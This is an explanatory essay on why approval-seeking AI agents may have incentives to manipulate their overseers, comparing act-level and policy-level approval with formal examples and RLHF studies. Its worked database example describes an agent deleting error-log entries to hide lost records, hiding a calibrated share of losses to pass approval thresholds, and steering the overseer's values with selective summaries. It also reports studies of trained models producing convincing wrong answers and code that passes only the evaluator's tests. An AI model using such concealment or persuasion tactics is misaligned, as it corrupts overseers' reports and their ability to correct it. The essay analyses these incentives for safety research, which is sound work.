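# Incentives to manipulate overseers under act-level and policy-level approval

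## What is the difference between approving an act and approving a policy?

An approval-seeking agent chooses its actions according to how an overseer would score them. In AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, the agent is an AI system and the overseer is usually a person. Developers already train chatbots on human ratings, and researchers have proposed agents whose only aim is a high rating. An agent's score depends on what the overseer believes, and the agent's actions can change those beliefs, so it may score higher by influencing the overseer than by working on the task. How much it can gain this way depends on what the overseer scores and when.

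A homeowner who hires a gardener while she spends the summer abroad faces the same choice on a small scale. The gardener is the agent, the owner is the overseer, and the gardener's pay rises with the owner's scores. Under act-level approval, the gardener writes to her about each job, which counts as an act, and she scores it. Each score depends on her views that day, including whatever she has come to believe from the summer's letters and photographs.

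Under the other arrangement, policy-level approval, the gardener hands the owner a book of rules in May: water after a week without rain, cut down a tree if more than half of its branches are dead, call if a wall comes down. The book covers everything the gardener might find, so it is a policy, a rule that specifies what the agent does for every observation it might receive. The owner gives the whole book one score before she leaves, and nothing she reads in July changes that score.

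In both cases the score is normally an estimate of how good the results will be. That estimate can be difficult to make for a single act. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) points out that one usually cannot value an action without knowing what the agent will do in the situations it leads to. For example, digging up a lawn in April is a good idea only if somebody sows grass in May. An overseer who scores acts therefore has to make assumptions about the agent's later behavior, which a policy would specify.

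### Approval act by act

The act-level scheme has its best-known statement in a blog post. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom rates anything in reality. If Arthur has a component that answers questions in ordinary language, the question is roughly this: if Hugh understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is on a scale from 0 to 1, what would he answer? (The post also considers learning Hugh's ratings from examples, as a harder case.)

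Christiano proposed this as an alternative to agents that pursue a goal. A programmer who gives a capable agent a slightly wrong goal may end up with a system that never corrects the mistake, and judging outcomes directly would require an overseer who could evaluate the entire future. Arthur needs only Hugh's opinion of the next action. But when Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good moves, so his play is limited by the ability of the weaker player. Christiano hopes to raise that limit by letting the hypothetical Hugh think for far longer than the real one could, with computers and assistants to help.

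Much also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In one of the post's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests two corrections, probably to be used together. Hugh should give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, before anyone could see the outcome, and his ratings should reflect how bad the possible outcomes are. If a safe crossing earned 1, staying put 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge 0, Arthur would stay put.

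The post is less clear about when Hugh judges. It lists the benefit of hindsight among the hypothetical Hugh's resources, which suggests that he has seen some results. Based on a later comment by Christiano, Oesterheld thinks Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer looks only at the action and does not observe its consequences. On that reading, Hugh gives his approval in advance, but he still understands the current situation, so his standpoint changes as events unfold.

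### Approval of a whole policy

The second proposal, in Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018), responds to a challenge from Stuart Armstrong, who had been studying how hard it is to infer human values from behaviour. Demski had claimed that an AI could learn a person's values perfectly and pursue them, yet still not do what that person wanted, because it would act on its own beliefs. His clearest example is a plan that looks excellent on the AI's beliefs and terrible on the humans' beliefs, with no time to find out who is right. An AI that pursues human values using its own beliefs goes ahead with the plan. Under Demski's alternative, which grew out of a conversation with Andrew Critch, the AI does not go ahead, because it considers what the human, judging by her own probabilities and values, would want it to do on finding itself in a given state of information.

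He takes beliefs and values together partly because a person's choices reveal them only in combination. Someone who doesn't prepare for a flood may think one is very unlikely, or may care very little about what happens if one comes, and her choices fit either explanation. A robot that uses the combination doesn't need to separate the two.

Judging a policy does not require the judge to know everything the agent will know. A commenter on the post objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers ought to buy the ticket, even though its owner, unaware of this, would think the purchase a waste. Demski replied that whether the AI buys depends on what the owner thinks of it. If she considers it well calibrated about lotteries, she will like the policy of buying in such cases, and the AI will buy, but if she has no reason to trust it on that subject, she will not want it to buy even if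 it believes it has the winning numbers.

Demski first called the idea "policy approval" but soon regretted the name because it sounded too much like "approval-directed agent", which he said means something different. He thought the two ideas were not similar enough to both be called "approval". Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, suggested "policy alignment" as a counterpart to "value alignment", and Demski edited the post to use that name. He did not explain the difference at length, but the two designs show one. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate one action in the current situation if he thought about it. Demski's robot estimates the person's beliefs and values, and works out what they recommend for each state of information the robot might be in.

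Demski modelled his proposal on updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, the optimal agent is the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The agent still reacts to what it sees, because the mapping assigns an action to each observation, but it doesn't revise the prior it uses to rank the mappings. Academic philosophers know a related idea as the ex ante perspective, which *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explains as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time. Demski's proposal replaces the agent's prior with the human's beliefs.

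### What the overseer judges, and when

Judging from an earlier standpoint doesn't always mean judging a policy, even within updateless decision theory. The first version of the theory kept the prior fixed but picked each act separately. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks each act separately can take $10 if, under its prior, $10 is the more likely choice for the other result, while an agent that picks the whole policy takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

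With approval the two questions give four arrangements, and the gardener can work under any of them.

| What the owner scores | In advance | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **An act** | She reads the plan for one job and scores it before the gardener starts. | She scores one finished job from the gardener's photographs. |
| **A policy** | She scores the whole book of rules in May, before she leaves. | She comes home in September and scores the book by the state of the garden. |

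"Policy-level approval" here always means the lower left cell, in which the overseer gives the whole policy one score based on the beliefs and values they hold at a fixed time before the agent acts. The owner also scores a policy in September, but that score does not qualify because the gardener has had all summer to shape the owner's beliefs. "Act-level approval" covers both upper cells, because even when the owner scores plans in advance, they have already read the June letters when they score the July plan, so the letters can influence that score.

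*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method from Google DeepMind that scores acts in advance. An overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks for the future, and the reward must not depend on observing what the step led to. Oesterheld contrasts an overseer who scores a single act after seeing how much money it made with one who sees only the act. He also mentions evidence that electorates often reward or punish incumbents retrospectively, which is roughly what the owner does in September.

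### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence on the overseer's beliefs or judgments that raises approval by means the overseer would reject if aware of them. A gardener who wants an easy day's work might photograph the one dead branch on a healthy pear tree so that the owner approves of felling the tree. The photograph is genuine and the gardener has told no lie, but the owner would object if she knew how he had chosen it. Changing her mind is not manipulation in itself. A letter reporting a real fungus at the root would also make her more likely to approve, and she would be glad to have it.

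Definitions of manipulation vary a great deal. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed the earlier ones and described them along four axes:

- **Incentive:** influencing the human would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, as opposed to influencing people by accident.
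- **Covertness:** the human is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

Carroll and colleagues found a problem with each proposed element of a definition of manipulation. An incentive is neither sufficient, since a system may never learn to exploit it, nor necessary, since a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by chance. There is no agreed way to measure intent, yet a definition without it would include behaviour that a system tried once while exploring. Including harm requires contested value judgments. Dropping harm and counting all intentional influence would classify a program as manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. Carroll and colleagues reached no consensus definition, but they judged that systems trained on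 human ratings likely have an incentive to win the raters' approval by any means, including manipulation.

People disagree most about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must be, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she assents and coercion if she does not. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses their account, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns against tying it too closely to manipulation. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people call them manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes. That entry, revised in 2026, sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes ordinary cases that each kind fails to cover. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman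 and Shlomo Cohen, deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

Recent work on AI has not settled on one definition of manipulation either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, requires that the influence be covert and interfere with rational deliberation. It credits this definition to Carroll and colleagues, although they had offered axes of manipulation rather than a single definition.

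People also disagree about whether to judge manipulation by its method or its result. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it by its method, which circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and they count this as a harm even if nothing bad follows. By their reading, the EU's AI Act forbids such techniques only where significant harm results or is likely. The choice matters in practice because, in their experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

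The definition based on what the overseer would reject avoids some of these disputes. It includes nagging, because an overseer can be fully aware of a tactic and still reject it. It doesn't require proof of intent or harm. Its weakness is that it relies on the overseer's own standards, and if those have already shifted, she may reject less than she once would have.

### Control incentives

Of the four axes, incentive is the one that a designer can best study before building anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do so with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximises. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable through its choice. (Their full term is "instrumental control incentive".) For a gardener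 whose owner scores a job after seeing the photographs, a minimal diagram is:

```
gardener's act ───► owner's beliefs ───► approval
      │                                     ▲
      └─────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The act affects approval directly, since the owner scores the act itself, and also through what she believes. To test for a control incentive over her beliefs, imagine that the gardener could choose the act's effect on her beliefs separately from all of its other effects. If that choice would make a difference to the expected score, the incentive exists. In symbols, there is a control incentive over a variable *X* when, for every optimal policy,

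E[*U*(*X*_d) | context] ≠ E[*U* | context].

The context is what the agent observes before deciding. The right side is the expected utility under the optimal policy. The left side is the expected utility if *X* alone took the value it would have had under a decision *d*, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which change the clicks, so the system has an incentive to shape those opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, the path through the changed opinions disappears, and so does the incentive.

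A path in the diagram shows that an incentive can arise, but not how strong it is. Carroll and colleagues stress that the agent will not necessarily act on the incentive, since limited data or poor training may prevent it from learning how. If there is no path, the agent has nothing to gain from changing the overseer's beliefs, but it may still change them as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons.

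## When does shaping an overseer's later beliefs pay?

When an overseer judges an action afterwards, she relies on evidence that the agent often helps to produce. Whether the agent gains by tampering with that evidence depends on how she interprets it and what kind of score she gives. A single example, with a few variations, covers the main cases.

An AI agent moves a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The migration loses some records with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. A loss leaves entries in an error log, which the overseer reads the next morning before she scores the job. If the agent leaves the log alone, she learns of the loss and a colleague restores the records from a backup. If the agent deletes the entries, the log looks the same as it would after a migration without loss. The overseer values a migration without loss at 10, a reported and repaired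 loss at 6, and a hidden loss at 0. Her score is her best estimate of that value.

### An overseer who trusts clean logs

Suppose she takes every clean log as proof that nothing went wrong and gives it 10. After a loss, the agent scores 10 by deleting the entries and 6 by leaving them. Over many migrations, an agent that always hides losses averages 10, while one that always reports them averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. But the hiding agent's results are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her on average, so her scores for that agent average 2 points too high.

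Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a very similar case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, when the people see only part of what the system did. In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computation on its chips. The agent can redirect the error messages so that they don't appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, an evaluator cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed one, and the training rewards whatever makes the log look good to her.

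Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent raises its score by making the evaluator overestimate its results more than she otherwise would. In *overjustification*, it accepts worse results to stop her from underestimating them. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that gets her highest ratings without truly being the best must show at least one of these behaviours.

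A suspicious overseer is harder to exploit. If she thinks a clean log conceals a loss with probability *h*, she gives it 10(1 − *h*), which is more than the 6 she gives a report as long as *h* is below 0.4. In the CUDA example the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the evaluator's extra penalty for hiding a failure. With *r* = 1, hiding is advantageous unless she believes that silence conceals a failure with probability above 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents under different levels of suspicion, the agents switched from hiding errors to leaving them visible exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

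However, an evaluator's suspicion can also lead the agent to make worse choices. In another run, the installation had only a 10% chance of working, so the agent should have skipped it. But the evaluator was 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a concealed failure, so the agent learned to attempt the installation openly.

### An overseer who knows the policy

Now suppose that the overseer knows what the agent does after a loss, knows that losses happen 20% of the time, and reasons correctly from both. If the agent always hides losses, every log is clean, so she can't tell from a clean log whether a loss occurred. She scores each one 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is also the average value of the results. If the agent always reports losses, she scores clean logs 10 and reported losses 6. Her average score is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which again equals the average value of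 the results.

The two averages match because of the law of total expectation. Write *V* for the value of the results, *L* for whatever the overseer sees and π for the agent's policy. Her score is the expected value of the results given what she sees, and its average is

E_π[ E_π[*V* | *L*] ] = E_π[*V*].

An overseer who knows the agent's policy can work out how likely each outcome is given a log, and she scores the log at the average value of those outcomes, weighted by likelihood. Her average score across all cases therefore equals the average value of the outcomes, so the agent can make her overrate some cases only by making her underrate others. When it hides losses, she overrates the failed migrations by 8 points and underrates the perfect ones by 2. The perfect ones are four times as common, so the errors cancel.

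Lang and colleagues prove the same result for agents that act over many steps. They note that such an evaluator could give correct feedback on average without observing anything, by working out the policy's value. They also call the assumptions unrealistic, and for most AI systems they are far from being met, because the evaluator would need the complete policy, a correct model of the environment and flawless reasoning.

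Still, the result matters for comparing acts with policies. If the overseer could see which policy the agent had picked, an agent that wanted the highest average score would pick reporting, which averages 9.2 against 8 for the other policy. She would have ranked the two the same way before the migration began. No policy that she knows and understands can raise the average score she gives above what its results are worth.

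### Why the agent hides losses anyway

The agent in the example, though, decides what to do out of the overseer's sight, at night, after the migration has failed. At that point only the agent knows about the loss, and nothing it does can change what the overseer already expects of it. If she expects it to hide losses, she will give a clean log 8 and a report 6, so the agent deletes the entries.

Honesty also cannot last if the overseer starts out expecting it. She would then give clean logs 10, and the agent would gain 4 points by deleting the entries after a loss. If she expects the agent to hide some losses and report others, her score for a clean log falls between 8 and 10, still well above the 6 she gives a reported loss. Hiding every loss is therefore the example's only equilibrium, meaning the only conduct the agent has no reason to change once the overseer correctly expects it.

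The overseer's results are worth 8 and the agent's average score is 8, when both could be 9.2. The agent would be better off if it were unable to alter the log. Resolving to be honest would not be enough, because after the next loss the agent would again face a choice between 8 and 6.

More frequent losses weaken the agent's incentive to hide them but don't remove it. If the migration fails with probability *p* and the agent always hides the loss, a clean log scores 10(1 − *p*), which falls below 6 once *p* exceeds 0.4. Above that point, the agent hides only some of its losses. At *p* = 0.5 it hides two out of three, so a clean log is worth exactly 6 to the overseer and the agent gains nothing by hiding more.

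Distrust also lowers an agent's score after a perfect migration, because its clean log scores 8 for work worth 10. Suppose the agent can prove that nothing is missing by comparing the two databases record by record, which takes the system offline for a night and lowers the value to the overseer by 1 point. A proven success scores 9, so the agent runs the comparison. Once it does this after every perfect migration, a clean log without a comparison can only mean a hidden loss and scores 0, so the agent starts to report its losses, which scores 6. The average score is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. This is better than 8, but the company loses many nights of service to get proof it would not need if it could rely on the agent to report losses.

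### Careers and office politics

Economists have studied the same trap in careers. In the model that Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, set out, a manager's output in a given year is the sum of talent, effort and luck:

*y* = η + *a* + ε.

Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's talent η. Employers see only output, and competition forces them to pay each year what they expect the manager to produce. The manager has a reason to work harder than the current year's pay would justify, because employers may mistake the extra output for talent.

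Suppose employers learn as much about a manager's talent from one year's output as they knew before, so they move their estimate halfway towards the level implied by that output. An unexpected extra unit of output then raises the manager's pay by 1/2 unit in the second year, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth, which makes some extra effort worthwhile. But employers can make the same calculation, so they expect the effort and subtract it before they judge talent. Holmström compares the manager's position to a rat race. The extra effort doesn't mislead employers, but a manager who stopped making it would look less talented than he is, because they would still subtract it. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed some mathematical errors in the model and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

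The manager's case differs from the database case because his effort produces something, while deleting a log only destroys information. In a version of the model where talent keeps changing and the manager does not discount the future, he works exactly as hard as he should. An agent's wish to impress its judges can thus benefit them if good work is the best way to impress them, but it works against them when the agent has an easier way, such as deleting log entries.

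The incentive to shape judges' beliefs also depends on how much the judges still have to learn and how long their opinion will matter. In Holmström's basic model, effort is highest at the start of a career and falls towards zero as employers become sure of the manager's talent. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, add that career concerns are stronger the further a worker is from retirement, because a changed belief then benefits the worker for longer. By the same reasoning, an agent whose log will affect its assignments for five years has more to gain from deleting an entry than one about to go out of service.

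A manager can also influence beliefs by preventing evidence from arising. Holmström considers a manager who alone knows which investments are available to the firm, and whose talent affects whether they succeed. If his future pay is proportional to the firm's belief in his talent, the law of total expectation again implies that his expected pay is the same whether or not he invests. Investing only makes his pay riskier, so a manager who dislikes risk will report that he found nothing worth proposing, and the firm has no way to check.

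Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, apply similar reasoning to whole organisations. They define "influence costs" as the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, including losses from the organisation's attempts to stop them. For example, employees distort or withhold information, and candidates for promotion polish their credentials when they could be working.

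Milgrom and Roberts explain why management will find it difficult to ignore such attempts. A firm that wants its staff to work hard would like to promise promotion to the most productive worker. But when the time comes to choose, it would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new post, which it judges partly by the credentials people have built up. Employees foresee this and build credentials. The firm would do better if it could commit in advance, but the authority managers need to make useful decisions also allows them to break such promises.

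The database overseer is in the same position. She could stop the concealment by promising to give a reported loss 10, the same as a clean log. The agent would then gain nothing by deleting entries, and she would get results worth 9.2. But when a report arrives, the job is worth 6 to her. If the agent knows she will give her honest estimate at that point, the promise changes nothing. Keeping the promise would also hurt her if the agent had any control over the risk of loss, since the agent would score 10 however careless it had been.

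Firms often make this kind of trade-off. According to Milgrom and Roberts, large Japanese companies insulated employees from the effects of decisions through lifetime employment, small pay differences within age groups and promotion largely by seniority. This let the companies consult staff widely without inviting too much lobbying. Other organisations restrict communication between decision makers and the people their decisions affect. All these measures have drawbacks, because less qualified people get important jobs and useful information never reaches senior managers.

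Milgrom and Roberts also doubt that decision makers can always see through distorted information. Sometimes they can, by allowing for the motives of whoever supplied it. But the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending, cannot tell how far officers are driven by rivalry between the services, personal ambition or real concern for national security. Even if it could, it would not know what information the officers had. An overseer who must judge thousands of lines of logs from a system she barely understands is more like Congress than like the ideal reasoner in the previous calculations.

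### When the overseer gives a verdict

So far the overseer has given a number that varies smoothly with her beliefs. Many overseers instead accept or reject a piece of work, or choose the better of two answers. The law of total expectation still limits what the agent can do to an overseer's average belief, but it no longer limits how often she approves.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and regards the two mistakes as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put this probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge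 knows how he designed the investigation and reasons perfectly.

With no investigation, she always acquits. With one that uncovers the truth every time, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
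|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

Half of the defendants in the upper row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of the defendants although she knows that 70% of them are innocent. Her beliefs are still right on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor has raised her belief in guilt to the threshold for conviction as often as possible, and never above it. This requires leaving her certain of innocence in the other cases, where she would have acquitted anyway.

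The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. An investigation that uncovered the truth would have made her right every time, so she would object to this design if she had a say in it, even though nobody has lied to her or concealed anything from her.

According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, whether a persuader gains from choosing what evidence to reveal depends on how his payoff varies with the other person's belief. If the graph of payoff against belief is a straight line, as with the overseer's numerical scores, no choice of evidence helps. If it bends downwards, like the pay of Holmström's cautious manager, the persuader prefers to reveal nothing. If it bends upwards, full disclosure is best. A verdict produces a step in the graph, and then the best strategy is often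 to reveal part of the truth. When the other person chooses from a limited number of options, such as a thumbs up or down or a rating out of five, the persuader can almost always gain something, provided there is any information he would want to share. With a very fine scale, the gain can become tiny.

The database agent can use the prosecutor's method. Suppose the overseer now approves the migration if she estimates its value to be at least 9 and rejects it otherwise. Suppose also that she knows the agent's policy and that the agent cannot depart from it.

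| Policy | Estimate after a clean log | Share of migrations approved | Average value of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every loss | 10 | 80% | 9.2 |
| Hide every loss | 8 | 0% | 8 |
| Hide four losses in nine | 9 | 89% | 8.67 |

The agent gets the most approvals by hiding four of every nine losses. At that rate, a clean log is just convincing enough for the overseer to approve, so she approves some failed migrations along with the perfect ones. Her estimates are correct on average, but this policy gives her worse results than honest reporting would. The agent chose the whole policy in advance, with her full knowledge. Choosing whole policies therefore doesn't protect her if the agent chooses them to maximise her later approval.

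The method depends on commitment. The prosecutor may design a misleading investigation but may not suppress its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They prove that a persuader who can commit in this way does at least as well as one who cannot. The database agent does much better with commitment. If it could decide afresh after each loss, it would delete the entries every time, so a clean log would be worth only 8 and the overseer would never approve anything. Binding the agent to a policy removes its temptation to hide every loss, but it also makes the overseer trust clean logs enough for the agent to gain by hiding some losses.

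*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between. In its main example, a central bank issues an official report under rules the country's leader has set in advance. With some probability the leader dictates the message instead, and the firm reading it cannot tell when this happens. In the same setup applied to the courtroom, the judge sees the true result of the investigation with probability *x*, and otherwise sees a result the prosecutor has picked, which always points to guilt. When *x* is 0.8, he can make up for her doubts with a more accurate investigation that implicates only 2/7 of the innocent, and he still wins 60% of the time. If *x* falls below 4/7, even a perfectly accurate investigation cannot convince her, and she never convicts.

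A persuader also needs to know the person he is persuading. The best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting when the evidence points to guilt, so a small mistake about her beliefs can ruin it. If she starts from a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.3, that evidence takes her only to about 0.49, and she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) examines this problem for an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know the prior probability of guilt. Robertson, an economist who studies judges with a particular aversion to convicting the innocent, finds that a prosecutor can gain even when that aversion is extreme, provided he does not underestimate it. If a judge required a probability of 0.9 to convict, for instance, the prosecutor could still win a third of his cases, slightly more than the 30% he would win by revealing everything.

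### The conditions under which it pays

An agent can gain from shaping later beliefs or judgments if any one of four conditions holds. The table gives the database agent's score under each.

| Condition | In the database example | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misjudged policy** | The overseer trusts clean logs | 9.2 on average | 10 on average |
| **Private news** | A loss has just occurred, and she expects the agent to hide it | 6 | 8 |
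| **Verdict with a threshold** | She approves if her estimate is at least 9 | 80% approved | 89% approved |
| **Changed values** | She comes to value a repaired loss at 9 | 9.2 on average | 9.8 on average |

With private news, the agent gains each time it manipulates the overseer, but its average score is lower than that of an agent that could not manipulate. Under the other conditions, manipulation raises the agent's average score.

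An overseer can misjudge a policy even when she knows exactly what it tells the agent to do, because she may be wrong about the conditions in which the agent will follow it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people start from different probabilities, each expects more information to bring the other's belief, on average, closer to his own starting point. Suppose the agent has found that the old database is in poor condition and puts the risk of loss at 60%, while the overseer still thinks it is 20%. If the agent openly follows a policy of hiding every loss, she scores every job at 8. If it reports losses, it expects an average score of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6, because she will learn from the reports how bad the database is. Hiding gives the agent a higher expected score whenever it puts the risk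 above 50%, unless she takes its choice of policy as a sign that it expects trouble.

By contrast, an agent that puts the risk at only 5% expects honest reporting to yield 9.8, so it wants her to see everything. Disagreement therefore encourages concealment only when the agent knows something that would disappoint her.

The law of total expectation does not apply when an overseer's values change. The law relates her earlier and later estimates of the same quantity, but if her values change, her later score measures a different quantity. The theorems about persuasion rule out such changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow do not allow the persuader to affect the other person's payoffs, and Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator whose values stay fixed.

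The database agent might send the overseer weekly summaries that focus on how much the company spends storing old records and how rarely anyone opens them. After a few months, she may come to see a repaired loss as minor and rate it 9. The agent can then report every loss truthfully and average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, although its work is still worth 9.2 by the values she held at the start. Knowing the policy and reading the logs carefully will not help her notice the difference, because she is right about everything that happened to the records.

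## Do trained language models shape their evaluators' beliefs?

The database agent compared its options and picked the one with the higher score. A language model can learn to hide failures without comparing options. During training it writes many answers, and an algorithm makes it more likely to write answers like those that scored well. If misleading answers score well, the model becomes more misleading. To show this, an experiment has to establish that the ratings favoured misleading answers and that training on those ratings made the model more misleading.

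### What the ratings reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pieces of work. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores new work in their place. The standard method treats each choice as if the person had seen everything. Lang and colleagues work out what the reward model learns when she has seen only part. If *G* is the true value of what the agent did, the reward model learns

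*G*_obs = E_B[*G* | what the evaluator saw],

where *B* stands for her beliefs about what might lie behind it. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average *G*_obs, which measures how good the work looks to her. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who chooses by her expectations, apart from random error. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

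The incentive extends to events the agent does not control, such as the random losses in the database example. In some of Lang and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring policy hides bad luck and gives something up to reveal good luck.

Developers might try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary training had led to a bad choice. The agent then chose the best action in three simulations but still hid errors in the fourth. In that simulation, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not learn from her comparisons how differently she valued the two outcomes. With real evaluators, developers would also have to find out what the evaluators believe.

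The theory assumes that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world, and not directly on what the agent tells her. This limitation matters a great deal for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer is both the act she scores and much of the evidence she uses to score it. The answer can therefore change her beliefs as she reads, even if she gives her rating before acting on the advice.

### Wrong answers that convince people

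Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per program.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The first imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the second was trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this crude reward agreed with their verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

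Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes and the full passage to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
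|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The last two columns use only items the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the change either.

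Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were consistent, and the evidence the model made up, such as statistics, was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which those programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was at fault.

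In the question-answering runs, however, the reward was more flawed than the paper had disclosed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll went through the code and found that the reward models were not given the passage. They scored each argument from only the question and the two answers. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. It could therefore still learn to write convincing arguments, though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

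Chandna and colleagues repeated the ChatbotArena version with complete passages, a newer model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text of the story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help checking the arguments.

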